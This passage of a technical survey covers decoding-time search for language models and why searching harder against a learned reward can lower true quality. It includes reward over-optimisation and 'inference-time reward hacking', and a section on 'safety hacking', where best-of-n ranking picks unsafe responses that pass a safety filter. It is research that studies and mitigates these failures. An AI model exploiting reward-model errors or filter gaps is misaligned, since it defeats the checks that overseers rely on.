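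score = Σₖ (1/k) × log(π*(yₖ) / π(yₖ)), for k = 1 to K,

where yₖ is the k-th token, and π* and π are its probabilities under the trained and the original model, given the text before it.

The factor 1/k favours early tokens heavily. In a response of 192 tokens, the first 48 carry about 76% of the total weight, so later tokens can hardly make up for a poor opening. TreeBoN thus emphasises the opening through its scores, while AdaSearch does so by sampling more candidates there.

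GPT-4 compared TreeBoN's responses with those of best-of-128 with an ordinary reward model, using 100 prompts per dataset and three random seeds. With the better of two DPO-trained scorers, TreeBoN won 61% to 65% of comparisons when responses were limited to 192 tokens and 55% to 58% when the limit was 768. With the other scorer, its win rates were similar at 192 tokens but fell to between 47% and 52% at 768.

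Qiu and colleagues also tested the tree and the scorer separately on AlpacaFarm. The table shows win rates against ordinary best-of-128, with standard errors of just under three points.

| Method | 192 tokens | 384 tokens | 576 tokens | 768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search with an ordinary reward model | 50.5% | 51.7% | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| Best-of-128 with the weighted DPO score | 60.1% | 56.9% | 58.3% | 54.9% |
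| TreeBoN, with both | 63.7% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 58.2% |

With an ordinary reward model, allocating candidates to promising prefixes made almost no difference. Using the DPO score without a tree gave about two-thirds of TreeBoN's advantage, and adding the tree gained another 2 to 6 points. With the other DPO-trained scorer, the tree's effect ranged from a gain of 10 points at 384 tokens to a loss of 2 at 768.

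TreeBoN with eight candidates per layer won 54.5% of comparisons against best-of-128 while generating one-sixteenth as many tokens. But the two methods used different scorers, and best-of-8 with TreeBoN's DPO score might have done nearly as well. The result therefore does not show that the tree saves that much compute.

Tests on grade-school mathematics used a process reward model as the scorer and the DPO-trained model as the generator. With responses limited to 192 tokens, TreeBoN solved 51.0% of the problems and best-of-128 solved 43.7%. With a 384-token limit, TreeBoN solved 95.7% and best-of-128 solved 97.3%. The tree seems to have helped only when the limit would otherwise have cut off many solutions, perhaps by keeping prefixes that were closer to an answer.

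### Cascade reward sampling: redrawing weak segments

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, let the base model determine where a block ends, and the score determine how many candidates the block gets. Their method, CARDS, uses the *entropy* of the next token, which is low when the base model strongly favours one token and high when many are about equally likely:

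H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the probability of token v. A segment ends when H reaches a threshold or the segment reaches a maximum length, such as 32 tokens. An entropy of 3, for instance, corresponds to about 20 equally likely tokens. Li and colleagues chose this signal because language models tend to be confident within a unit of meaning and uncertain at the start of the next.

The reward model then scores the prefix with the new segment attached. If the score r is at or above a threshold τ, the system accepts the segment. Otherwise, it accepts with probability

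exp((r − τ)/β),

and redraws the segment if it does not accept. The parameter β sets the tolerance for low scores. A segment that falls short by β has a 37% chance of acceptance, and one that falls short by 2β has a 14% chance. A segment that starts well may need one draw, while a difficult one may need a dozen.

This resembles a stopping rule applied inside a response, but the threshold rises linearly, from slightly above the reward model's score for the prompt alone to a target for the complete response. Li and colleagues raise it because longer prefixes tend to score higher, and they start it relatively high because they consider early segments more important.

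The target is the same for every prompt, although reward scores for different prompts may not be on the same scale. The system may therefore redraw many times on a prompt just because its scores tend to be low. Quamar and colleagues note that methods of this kind usually limit the number of redraws and then take the best candidate so far.

Li and colleagues compared CARDS with best-of-20 on HH-RLHF, using 128-token responses. The table gives averages per response, except for time, which is given per 100 responses.

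| Base model and method | Generated tokens | Reward-model calls | Minutes per 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 |
| Llama-7B, TreeBoN | 856 | 45 | 96.2 |
| Llama-7B, CARDS | 833 | 39 | 75.8 |
| Mistral-7B, best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 236.7 |
| Mistral-7B, TreeBoN | 593 | 33 | 63.4 |
| Mistral-7B, CARDS | 548 | 27 | 48.4 |

With Llama-7B, segments averaged about 21 tokens, so a full response had about six. Each segment took between six and seven draws. CARDS generated a third as many tokens as best-of-20, and GPT-4 gave its responses a higher average score, 6.28 against 5.80. With Mistral-7B, the reward rose from 7.61 to 12.49, but the GPT-4 score rose only from 7.45 to 7.65. The same reward model guided the search and scored the responses, so the rise in reward overstates the improvement.

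The 70% saving in time depends on how best-of-20 ran. Both methods took about 0.055 seconds per generated token, which implies that best-of-20 generated its responses one after another. In parallel, the twenty responses could have taken about seven seconds, whereas CARDS, which draws its segments in sequence, needed about 45. CARDS saves compute, but a user could wait longer for its response than for parallel best-of-20. Li and colleagues list as an open problem how to run several such searches efficiently in one batch.

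Li and colleagues, who developed CARDS, and Qiu and colleagues, who developed TreeBoN, each found their own method better, but they used different base models and reward models. Li and colleagues found that CARDS used slightly fewer tokens than TreeBoN and that GPT-4 scored its responses higher with both base models. Qiu and colleagues gave both methods about 3,000 tokens per prompt and measured win rates against best-of-16 with responses of up to 192 tokens. TreeBoN won 63.2% of comparisons, CARDS 51.0%, and a simple form of speculative rejection 49.7%. The two groups also disagree about whether an ordinary reward model can score CARDS segments reliably.

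### Sharing continuations among beams

TreeBoN treats all surviving prefixes alike, although their scores may differ greatly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Every Rollout Counts*, ask how many continuations each prefix should get when the total for the next step is fixed at N. If prefix i leads to a correct solution with probability pᵢ per attempt and gets Bᵢ attempts, the chance of at least one success is

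1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^Bᵢ,

provided the attempts are independent.

If the system knew each prefix's success rate exactly, it should put all N attempts on the prefix with the highest rate. Spreading them makes sense only because a process reward model's scores are uncertain. Wang and colleagues represent this uncertainty as a distribution of possible success rates around each normalised score wᵢ, with a parameter κ for confidence in the scores. A larger κ makes the distribution narrower.

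At very high confidence, the best prefix gets everything. At very low confidence, the model treats each prefix as either certain to succeed or certain to fail, so a second attempt from the same prefix teaches nothing and the best allocation gives one attempt to each of the top prefixes. In between, with k prefixes and scores that add up to 1, the optimal number is approximately

Bᵢ ≈ (N + kκ)wᵢ − κ.

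For example, suppose four prefixes have scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the confidence κ is 1, and there are 16 continuations to allocate. The formula allocates 7, 5, 3 and 1, while beam search that keeps two prefixes would allocate 8, 8, 0 and 0. Unlike beam search, the formula continues even the lowest-scoring prefix and gives the top prefix more continuations than the second.

An existing method, Reward Balanced Search (REBASE), comes close to this rule. It gives each prefix a share proportional to exp(R/T), where R is the prefix's score and T controls how strongly the search favours high scores. Wang and colleagues found that REBASE did better than ordinary beam search, but they criticised it for giving each prefix a full share even when several express the same idea in different words.

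Suppose four prefixes have equal scores, but three set up the same equation and the fourth tries a different approach. With 16 continuations, REBASE gives the shared approach 12 and the different one 4. If the shared approach is wrong, three-quarters of the budget is used to extend prefixes with the same mistake.

Direction-Oriented Resource Allocation, or DORA, corrects for this duplication. A separate model turns each prefix into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and DORA uses these lists to measure how similar the prefixes are. It then gives a smaller share of the budget to prefixes that closely resemble others. In the example, it would give each approach 8 continuations if it identified the three duplicates perfectly.

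Wang and colleagues describe DORA as provably optimal, but their proof assumes that each approach should get a share of the budget proportional to exp(R/T), rather than deriving those shares from the success formula. The proof shows that DORA achieves these shares when prefixes fall neatly into groups with equal scores. It does not cover the final answer, which the system chooses by a majority vote weighted by the process reward model's scores.

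The main efficiency comparison used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on 500 competition mathematics problems. The budget is the number of solutions the search develops in parallel.

| Method | Parallel solutions | Accuracy | Compute relative to DORA | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 256 | 63.6% | 3.2 times | 345 seconds |
| REBASE | 256 | 67.4% | 3.5 times | 490 seconds |
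| DORA | 64 | 68.7% | 1 | 124 seconds |

The compute figure includes the scorer and the similarity model, unlike the figures in most comparisons in this field. The scorer used about 87% of REBASE's compute because it was seven times as large as the base model. DORA's similarity model used more than twice as much compute as its base model, but DORA's total was still far smaller than REBASE's.

The size of the saving calls for some caution because, when accuracy rises slowly with the budget, a lead of 1.3 points can correspond to a large difference in the number of solutions. DORA's lead was larger on the harder problems, which Wang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions that give more opportunities to reallocate.

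### Branching where the base model is uncertain

All these methods reallocate compute only after they have a reward score. Next-token entropy is available earlier and requires no scorer, because it is calculated from probabilities the base model already produces. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) calculates this entropy for each live prefix and uses it to set the number of branches, up to a maximum beam size. A prefix with several likely continuations therefore gets more branches than one with a single obvious continuation.

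Two training methods use a similar signal to decide where to explore alternatives. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) trains language-model agents, which act in steps such as calling a tool. It starts from one complete attempt and adds branches at the steps with the highest entropy, at least 64 tokens apart by default. The paper argues that branches at confident steps waste the budget by producing near-duplicates. *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (2026) uses increases in entropy over a reference level and shifts later branches towards paths with fewer branches so far. Both methods aim to produce varied training data, so their results do not show whether using entropy to place branches improves search with a fixed base model.

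Entropy measures how many continuations are likely, but the gain from extra candidates depends on how much those continuations differ in quality. When a story needs a name for a character, entropy is high, but hundreds of names may be equally good, so extra branches achieve nothing. In a mathematical solution, the base model may assign 95% probability to a wrong sign, so entropy is low even though an alternative could correct the answer. The reward variance that Quamar and colleagues measured is closer to the difference in quality, but a system can observe it only after drawing and scoring several candidates.

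## Why searching harder against a learned reward can lower true quality

Candidates for the same prompt get different scores partly because they differ in quality and partly because the reward model makes mistakes. Selecting by score cannot separate the two, so the highest-scoring response is likely to be better than average, but its score is also likely to be too high. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value and so overpays.

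Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 30 responses then scores 2.9 above the mean on average, half from quality and half from error. With 1,000 responses, the average rises to 4.6, split the same way. Errors of this kind make the proxy reward overstate the gain, but more search still improves the response.

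For such errors, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the real share of the score's rise is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). This share is always positive, so these errors alone can't make quality fall. Quality still fell under heavy selection in their experiments, so other kinds of error must have been present.

### How far a search moves from the base model

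The usual measure of selection pressure is the *KL divergence* between the responses a search returns and those the base model would give:

D = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the search returns response y, and π₀(y) is its probability under the base model. The unit is the nat. A search that returns a random response from the base model's top 2% has a divergence of log 50, or 3.9 nats.

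For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This value is exact when responses never repeat and scores never tie, and an upper bound otherwise. For example, if the base model always wrote the same response, best-of-n would return that response too, and the divergence would be zero.

In blockwise search, the divergence of the whole response is the sum of the average divergences of its blocks, so adding the limits for the blocks gives a limit for the whole response. The table applies this to searches from earlier sections.

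| Search | Generated tokens | Limit on divergence | Best-of-n with the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-30 | 3,840 | 2.4 nats | n = 30 |
| Blockwise, 64, 32, 16 and 8 candidates | 3,840 | 8.7 nats | n ≈ 16,500 |
| Blockwise, 30 candidates in each of 4 blocks | 3,840 | 9.7 nats | n ≈ 46,000 |
| Best-of-120 | 15,360 | 3.8 nats | n = 120 |
| Best-of-240 | 30,720 | 4.5 nats | n = 240 |

Search methods that use the same compute can therefore apply different amounts of pressure. Changing from best-of-30 to blockwise search with the same number of tokens can quadruple the divergence. Moving samples between prompts has a much smaller effect. For example, AdaBoN can give one prompt up to 240 samples instead of 120, which adds only about 0.7 nats of divergence.

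A search may stay well below its limit. If four blocks add independent, normally distributed amounts of equal spread to the score, picking the best of 30 candidates for each block gives an average total that best-of-n would need roughly 26,000 responses to match. But in Quamar and colleagues' test of DeepSeek on HarmfulQA, the final reward from uniform blockwise search was no higher than that from best-of-30. If fragment scores are poor predictors of the final score, blockwise search can move far from the base model without raising the final proxy reward.

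Gao and colleagues also warn against using divergence to compare methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial model than best-of-n did for the same change in quality. A search can also change features of a response that are unrelated to its score, which increases the divergence but not the risk of exploiting scoring errors. The blockwise figures show only how much the search could over-optimise.

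Stopping early saves samples but doesn't necessarily reduce optimization pressure. Accepting the first response in the top 2% matches the average percentile of best-of-99 with about half the samples, but its divergence from the base model is 3.9 nats, compared with 3.6 for best-of-99.

### The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted

To measure the decline without paying for huge numbers of human judgments, Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then selected responses with a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

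With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold reward under best-of-n followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The coefficient α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. Both changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then tested it with up to 60,000.

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Because divergence grows with the logarithm of n, the gain falls very slowly as n increases past the peak. If quality peaks at n = 100, doubling n to 200 loses less than 1% of the gain, and losing all of it would take about five million samples.

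On this curve, the extra 0.7 nats that AdaBoN can add to one prompt would do little harm near the peak, but blockwise search could do much more. If best-of-30 were exactly at the peak, four blocks of 30 could reach four times the divergence, and at that limit the whole gain would disappear. The warning about comparing methods applies here, so this calculation only shows how large the problem could be.

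Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak gold reward and reduced over-optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the base model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for both.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. They assume that true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain over the base model is at most

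σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data provide no information about the others, so selection can gain only by finding the best of the suitable responses among those 2M.

Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, further search cannot raise the limit. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so doubling the preference data, M, can at most roughly double the useful number of samples. In the paper's own construction, that number grows only as the square root of M.

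The resulting formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The bound describes where gains must stop but does not show that quality falls afterwards.

### Peak and fall on problems with known answers

A gold reward model can share errors with the proxies trained on its labels. Using problems with checkable answers avoids this weakness. Schweisthal and colleagues stored 512 responses to each of 1,319 grade-school maths problems and selected among them with two reward models.

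With an older 1.4-billion-parameter reward model trained on the OpenAssistant conversations, best-of-256 lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points compared with a single sample, and no other budget above one sample improved it. Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.5 points at n = 256, although a smaller budget would have gained at least 0.3. Gemma-2-2B gained 4.2 points but could have gained at least 4.8 with fewer samples. For all three models, the reward model's score for the selected answer rose with n.

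With a newer 1.7-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series, all three base models gained accuracy at n = 256, Gemma by about 24 points. Whether accuracy fell therefore depended on the pairing of base model and reward model. Where it did fall, the drop was small, although Qwen's results were slightly worse despite 256 times as many responses.

### When true quality has to fall

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so its result depends on how quality varies with score rank. Let u be a response's percentile among the base model's responses to the prompt, written as a fraction, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at that percentile. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, call Q the *calibration curve* and write the average quality of best-of-n as

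V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1.

The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ puts more weight on the highest-scoring responses as n grows. With 64 samples, the selected response comes from the top 1% nearly half the time. Errors confined to that 1% hardly affect a reward model's average accuracy, so the model can rank most responses well and still do badly in best-of-n.

The gain from one more sample is

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

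An additional sample changes the output only if it outranks the current best, and quality then changes by the difference in Q between their two ranks. If Q never falls as rank improves, more samples never reduce average quality, V. If Q rises and then falls near the top, V also rises and then falls as samples are added. The closer Q's peak is to the top rank, the more samples it takes for the decline in V to appear.

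In a related earlier result, Khalaf and colleagues prove that under best-of-n, true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses direction exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. Over-optimisation is only one of these possible outcomes, despite the theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking".

As printed, the theorem covers every bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose responses are correct if their scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and wrong otherwise. The accuracy of best-of-n is then

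0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

It rises to 61% at n = 3, falls to 5% at n = 45 and climbs back to 63% at n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. Gui and colleagues prove that V cannot change direction more often than Q does. The single-peak result therefore requires a calibration curve that changes direction at most once, and a curve averaged over many prompts may change direction more often.

Whether true quality eventually falls with more search depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Suppose two responses both score 6, but one has a quality of 1 and an error of 5, while the other has a quality of 0 and an error of 6. If errors follow a standard normal distribution, an error of 5 is about 245 times as likely as an error of 6, so a high score is strong evidence of higher quality. If errors follow a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has *heavy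 tails*, an error of 5 is only 1.9 times as likely. At a score of 100, an error of 99 is only 1.04 times as likely as one of 100, so the score is almost no evidence of quality.

Gui and colleagues derive what happens to a bounded true quality as n grows:

| Scoring errors | Average quality of the selected response |
|---|---|
| Bell-shaped | Keeps rising towards the best possible |
| Laplace, with thicker tails than a bell curve | Levels off above the base model's average |
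| Heavy-tailed | Returns to the base model's average, after a peak if some budget improved on it |
| Bell-shaped, but with the largest spread for bad responses | Can end below the base model's average |

The last row assumes the errors depend on quality, while the others assume they do not. In one simulated case where best-of-n failed, the reward model still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

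Gui and colleagues measured how common such failures are across 13 learned reward models and five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 pairs of model and task, the top eighth of responses by score was less accurate than the average response. All six involved a set of Python programming problems.

One of the six, Eurus-RM-7B, reached its best accuracy at n = 2 and lost 5.9 points by n = 32. For three others, every budget above one sample lowered accuracy, by 7.6 to 17.1 points at n = 32. One of those three had 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the problem. The other four tasks showed no such failure up to 32 responses, but this does not rule it out at larger budgets.

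In a separate test on competition mathematics, Gui and colleagues gave one reward model the answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 points lower at n = 256. When they hid the question but kept the normal chat format, accuracy did not clearly fall, so the unusual format of the answer-only input probably contributed to the drop.

### Choosing a smaller budget

The simplest remedy is to stop increasing n at the peak. *HedgeTune*, from Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the peak from a set of responses with both proxy scores and true rewards. It converts the scores to percentiles and finds the n at which the slope of average true reward is zero:

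∫ r(u)(1 + n log u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

where r(u) is the true reward at percentile u. The calculation needs no access to the base model's probabilities, but someone must supply true rewards, for example from human judges or from a stronger reward model that is too slow for everyday use. If the average curve turns more than once, a solution may be only a local peak, or even a low point.

The same procedure can tune two alternatives to best-of-n. *Soft best-of-n* draws n responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), so a smaller λ favors high scores less. *Best-of-Poisson* draws 1 + N responses, where N is a Poisson random variable with mean μ.

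Best-of-Poisson is designed to get nearly as much proxy reward as possible for a given divergence. When percentiles are the reward, its divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum for the same average reward. It is efficient only at raising the proxy, so it over-optimises like best-of-n if μ is too large. It also gives prompts unequal budgets at random, regardless of how much search each one needs.

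In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made true reward fall as the proxy score rose within the top 5%. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% higher true reward than best-of-n. They also trained 44-million-parameter proxies on preferences from a larger reward model and, in some runs, randomly corrupted a quarter of the labels. Tuning could recover the peak when true reward rose and then fell, but when a proxy was always misleading, the best setting was to ignore it and return an ordinary sample.

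Schweisthal and colleagues designed a rule for cases where the true outcome is known for only one response per prompt. For each candidate budget, *Safe Improvement* calculates a lower confidence bound on the gain over a single sample. It picks the budget with the highest bound, or one sample if no bound is positive.

For Qwen3.5-4B with the older reward model, always using 256 samples lost 1.5 points. Picking the budget with the highest estimated accuracy did harm in 73% of trials and lost 0.82 points on average. Safe Improvement cut these figures to 14% and 0.19 points, but its caution also reduced the gain when the reward model was good, from 22.9 to 20.6 points for Gemma with the Skywork model.

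The rule is meant to avoid harm with about 95% probability, but this holds only in the limit of large data sets. At n = 256, the estimate depended mostly on rare, high-ranking responses. The 3,973 problems therefore provided about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones, so the confidence intervals were too narrow.

Gui and colleagues set a cap for each combination of task and reward model. If the top-scoring responses in one half of the data are less accurate than average, they choose a cap using that half and test it on the other. Compared with best-of-32, caps raised accuracy by 9.2 points on the six failing combinations and by 0.85 points over all 65. Soft selection based on score ranks did about as well, with gains of 9.2 and 0.68 points.

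Accuracy among the top scores predicted almost perfectly where a cap would help, but so did the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy. Both require known outcomes. The spread of the highest scores doesn't require them, but it was a poor predictor.

### Pessimistic selection

Pessimistic methods can draw more samples than a cap would allow, but they limit how strongly they favour high scores. Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed one such method, InferenceTimePessimism, in 2025. Khalaf and colleagues report that Huang's team also proved that best-of-n over-optimises when the number of samples is large.

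The method limits the *coverage coefficient*

C = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y),

which is 1 when the search returns ordinary base-model responses and grows as it concentrates on rare ones. If ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on ordinary responses, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives an average error of at most ε√C on the selected ones. For best-of-n, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. The limit on the error is therefore 3.9ε at n = 30 and 11ε at n = 240, and it keeps growing with n.

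Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, use a version that multiplies each response's original probability by

max(0, (score − λ)/β).

λ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β weakens the preference for high scores, and C is at most 1 + (range of scores)/β. Suppose four candidates score 0, 1, 2 and 3. With β = 1, λ is 2/3 and the selection probabilities are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. With β = 0.25, the highest-scoring candidate is always selected, as in best-of-n.

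Drawing more candidates makes the calculation of these probabilities more accurate without raising the limit on C. But the limit does not identify errors, so pessimistic selection still favours overrated responses. It also gives up some of the benefit when the reward model's top scores are accurate.

Hsu, Lei and Chen proposed *Best-of-Tails* in 2026. As Gui and colleagues describe it, the method estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is and uses the estimate to choose a point between ordinary and pessimistic selection. It is easier to use than HedgeTune or a cap because it doesn't need known outcomes.

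But a heavy tail of scores can mean either a few excellent responses or a few very large scoring errors, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone. The poor result for score spread in Gui and colleagues' data supports this concern, although they did not run Best-of-Tails itself because their data lacked some of the quantities it needs.

### When a safety filter makes mistakes

Many systems reject responses that a safety model classifies as unsafe, then return the highest-scoring one that remains. Wachi and colleagues call it *safety hacking* when the returned response passes the filter but is unsafe. This can happen even with an accurate filter. If 1% of the base model's responses are unsafe, pass the filter, and outscore every safe response, best-of-100 returns an unsafe response 63% of the time and best-of-500 does so 99% of the time.

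In Wachi and colleagues' main experiment, the base model generated 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial prompts. Llama Guard filtered the responses, a reward model called Beaver ranked them, and a separate classifier labeled the selected responses safe or unsafe. The unsafe share rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. When they replaced Beaver with a Skywork reward model, the unsafe share at n = 256 was 6.8%.

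The filter and the candidates were identical in both runs, so the ranking caused the difference. In 1.6% of cases, every response that passed the filter was unsafe, so both reward models selected an unsafe one. The remaining failures, 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, occurred because an unsafe response outscored a safe one.

Pessimistic selection kept the share of unsafe responses closer to what random choice among the responses that passed the filter would give. This helped with Beaver, but with Skywork it raised the unsafe share from 6.8% under ordinary selection to 8.7%. Pessimistic selection also reduces the influence of a reward model that ranks safe responses higher.

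### What this means for unequal budgets

Best-of-n uses only the order of a prompt's reward-model scores, but the greedy rule for adaptive allocation also depends on their spread. A prompt with noisy scores can therefore receive extra samples even if its responses hardly differ in quality.

The earlier example, in which two prompts share eight samples, shows how this can reverse the right decision. Their scores have standard deviations of 2 and 1, and the greedy rule gives five samples to the first prompt and three to the second. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 for both prompts, and the first prompt's scores vary more only because of independent, normally distributed scoring errors. On average, quality for the first prompt then rises by only a quarter as much as its score.

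| Samples for the noisy prompt | Samples for the accurate prompt | Total proxy reward | Total true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3.17 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.09 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.86 | 1.59 |

The greedy split has the highest proxy reward and the lowest true quality, 7% below an equal split. More samples would still improve true quality on both prompts. The loss comes from sending samples where the apparent gain is mostly error, so a cap on n would not necessarily prevent it. To correct the allocation, the system would have to discount each prompt's expected gain according to how reliable its scores are.

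Heavy-tailed errors in the learned reward could make the problem worse. After its trial samples, AdaBoN gives more samples to prompts whose upper tail of scores suggests that further search would raise the best score substantially. Scoring errors can produce the same kind of tail, and when they do, true quality eventually falls as search increases.

Extra samples can also make rare failures more frequent, even though they add little divergence. If one response in a thousand is a serious error that outscores everything else, best-of-120 returns such an error 11% of the time and best-of-240 returns one 21% of the time. Moving samples between prompts raises the average risk if the allocation favours prompts where these errors are more common. It does not raise the average if the errors are equally common across prompts, because the prompts that lose samples become safer.

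Capping the number of samples for each prompt could prevent overshooting and leave more samples for other prompts. Suppose quality for one prompt follows the curve from Gao and colleagues and peaks at n = 10. At n = 120, the gain in quality is 42% below its peak, and at n = 240, it is 62% below. A cap of ten would avoid this loss and free at least 110 samples for prompts that can still improve.

The cap is hard to find because the system cannot locate the peak in true quality from trial-stage scores, and it normally has no known outcomes for a new prompt. It would have to predict the peak from other prompts. Schweisthal and colleagues suggest learning prompt-specific budgets as future work, while the caps that Gui and colleagues tested apply to a whole task.

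None of these studies directly tests whether adaptive allocation favours prompts with misleading scores, or whether prompt-specific caps prevent overshooting. Raman and colleagues measured AdaBoN's gains with the same reward model that guided the allocation, so neither effect can be detected from their win rates. Wachi and colleagues analyse only independent samples from a fixed base model. They suggest that searches that use scores to steer later generation may amplify errors more, but did not measure this.

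The closest evidence comes from Zuo and Zhu's tests that used a process reward model both to allocate search effort and to choose the final answer. Accuracy rose much less than coverage in these tests. Scoring errors probably prevented much of the method's potential gain, though it still did better than splitting the effort equally.

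## Errors in scoring unfinished responses

Best-of-n scores each response after the base model has finished it. A scoring error can make the system return the wrong response, but a better scorer could still pick the right one from the same set. Blockwise and beam search choose among unfinished responses. When the process reward model underrates a good prefix, the search drops it along with every response that could have followed, and uses the remaining samples to extend the prefixes it kept.

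The uniform blockwise search that Quamar and colleagues tested generates 90 of its 120 candidate blocks after choosing an opening. If that opening is a mistake, three-quarters of the budget goes into continuing it. Exponential decay leaves only 56 blocks for later, but it relies on the earliest scores to choose among 64 openings.

### How well partial scores predict final ones

Quamar and colleagues compared the scores of unfinished and complete responses on 50 HH-RLHF prompts, using one base model and one reward model. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third, while Kendall's τ rose from 0.42 to 0.84. If no scores tie, partial and final scores therefore put two responses in the same order 71% of the time after one block and 92% after three.

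Part of this rise is automatic, because after three of four blocks the prefix contains most of the final text. In the earlier toy calculation, each block adds an independent amount to the final score, with variances of about 1, 0.54, 0.36 and 0.25. Even with no scoring errors, the correlation would be 0.68 after the first block and 0.94 after the third.

Ranking candidates during the search is also harder than these figures suggest, because all candidates for the third block share the same first two blocks and differ only in the new text. In the toy calculation, the correlation among such candidates is 0.77 instead of 0.94. The paper doesn't specify whether the measured correlations pool responses to different prompts. Pooling could raise them further.

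An unfinished response's score can agree with the final score without reflecting true quality, because the same reward model produced both scores. If the model overrates confident-sounding text, it will overrate both a confident opening and the complete response that continues from it, so the two scores will agree but both will be too high.

Front-loaded schedules spend most of the budget where candidates vary most, but these measurements show that scores are least reliable there. Suppose half of the variance in first-block scores is error and later scores contain none. The toy calculation then gives the first block about 26 of the 120 candidates instead of 42, and the second block gets the most, with 38, so the variance of the scores no longer justifies front-loading.

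### When an outlier beats a good prefix

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, work out how often a search keeps the wrong prefix. They call a prefix *viable* if at least one continuation of it reaches the correct answer. They model each score as the prefix's true value plus a systematic bias and a random error. The random errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation σ for every candidate at a given step.

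Suppose a step has g viable and b non-viable candidates, and the search keeps only the one with the highest score. The probability that it keeps a non-viable one is at least

Φ(a)ᵍ × [1 − Φ(a + Γ/σ)ᵇ],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Γ is the largest advantage, bias included, that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one. The first factor is the chance that the errors of all viable candidates stay below a cutoff of a standard deviations. The second is the chance that at least one non-viable candidate has an error large enough to overcome its disadvantage and pass the same cutoff. The bound holds for every a, so the best bound comes from the a that makes the product largest.

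In an example that is not from the paper, the correct score is 1 for every viable candidate and 0 for every other candidate, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The table gives the actual probability of a wrong choice, the bound, and the probability that a beam of width four keeps no viable candidate.

| Viable candidates | Wrong choice when keeping one | Lower bound | No viable candidate among the top four |
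|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 29% | 12% | 3% |
| 1 of 64 | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| 8 of 64 | 7% | 2% | under 1% |

When only one of 64 candidates is viable, the search usually fails to select it, even though it should score two standard deviations of the scoring error above the rest. At least one of the other 63 is likely to be overscored by more than that, and the search selects the highest score. With eight viable candidates, the highest-scoring of them has usually been overscored too, so the search usually selects a viable one.

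A wider beam helps but does not remove the problem. With a beam width of four, the search fails only if at least four non-viable candidates outrank every viable one. However, for the same total number of candidates, widening the beam leaves fewer continuations for each survivor.

The risks also accumulate over the length of a solution. A search that keeps one prefix and chooses wrongly at 7% of steps has about a 48% chance of still being on a viable path after ten steps. With an error rate of 29% per step, the chance is about 3%.

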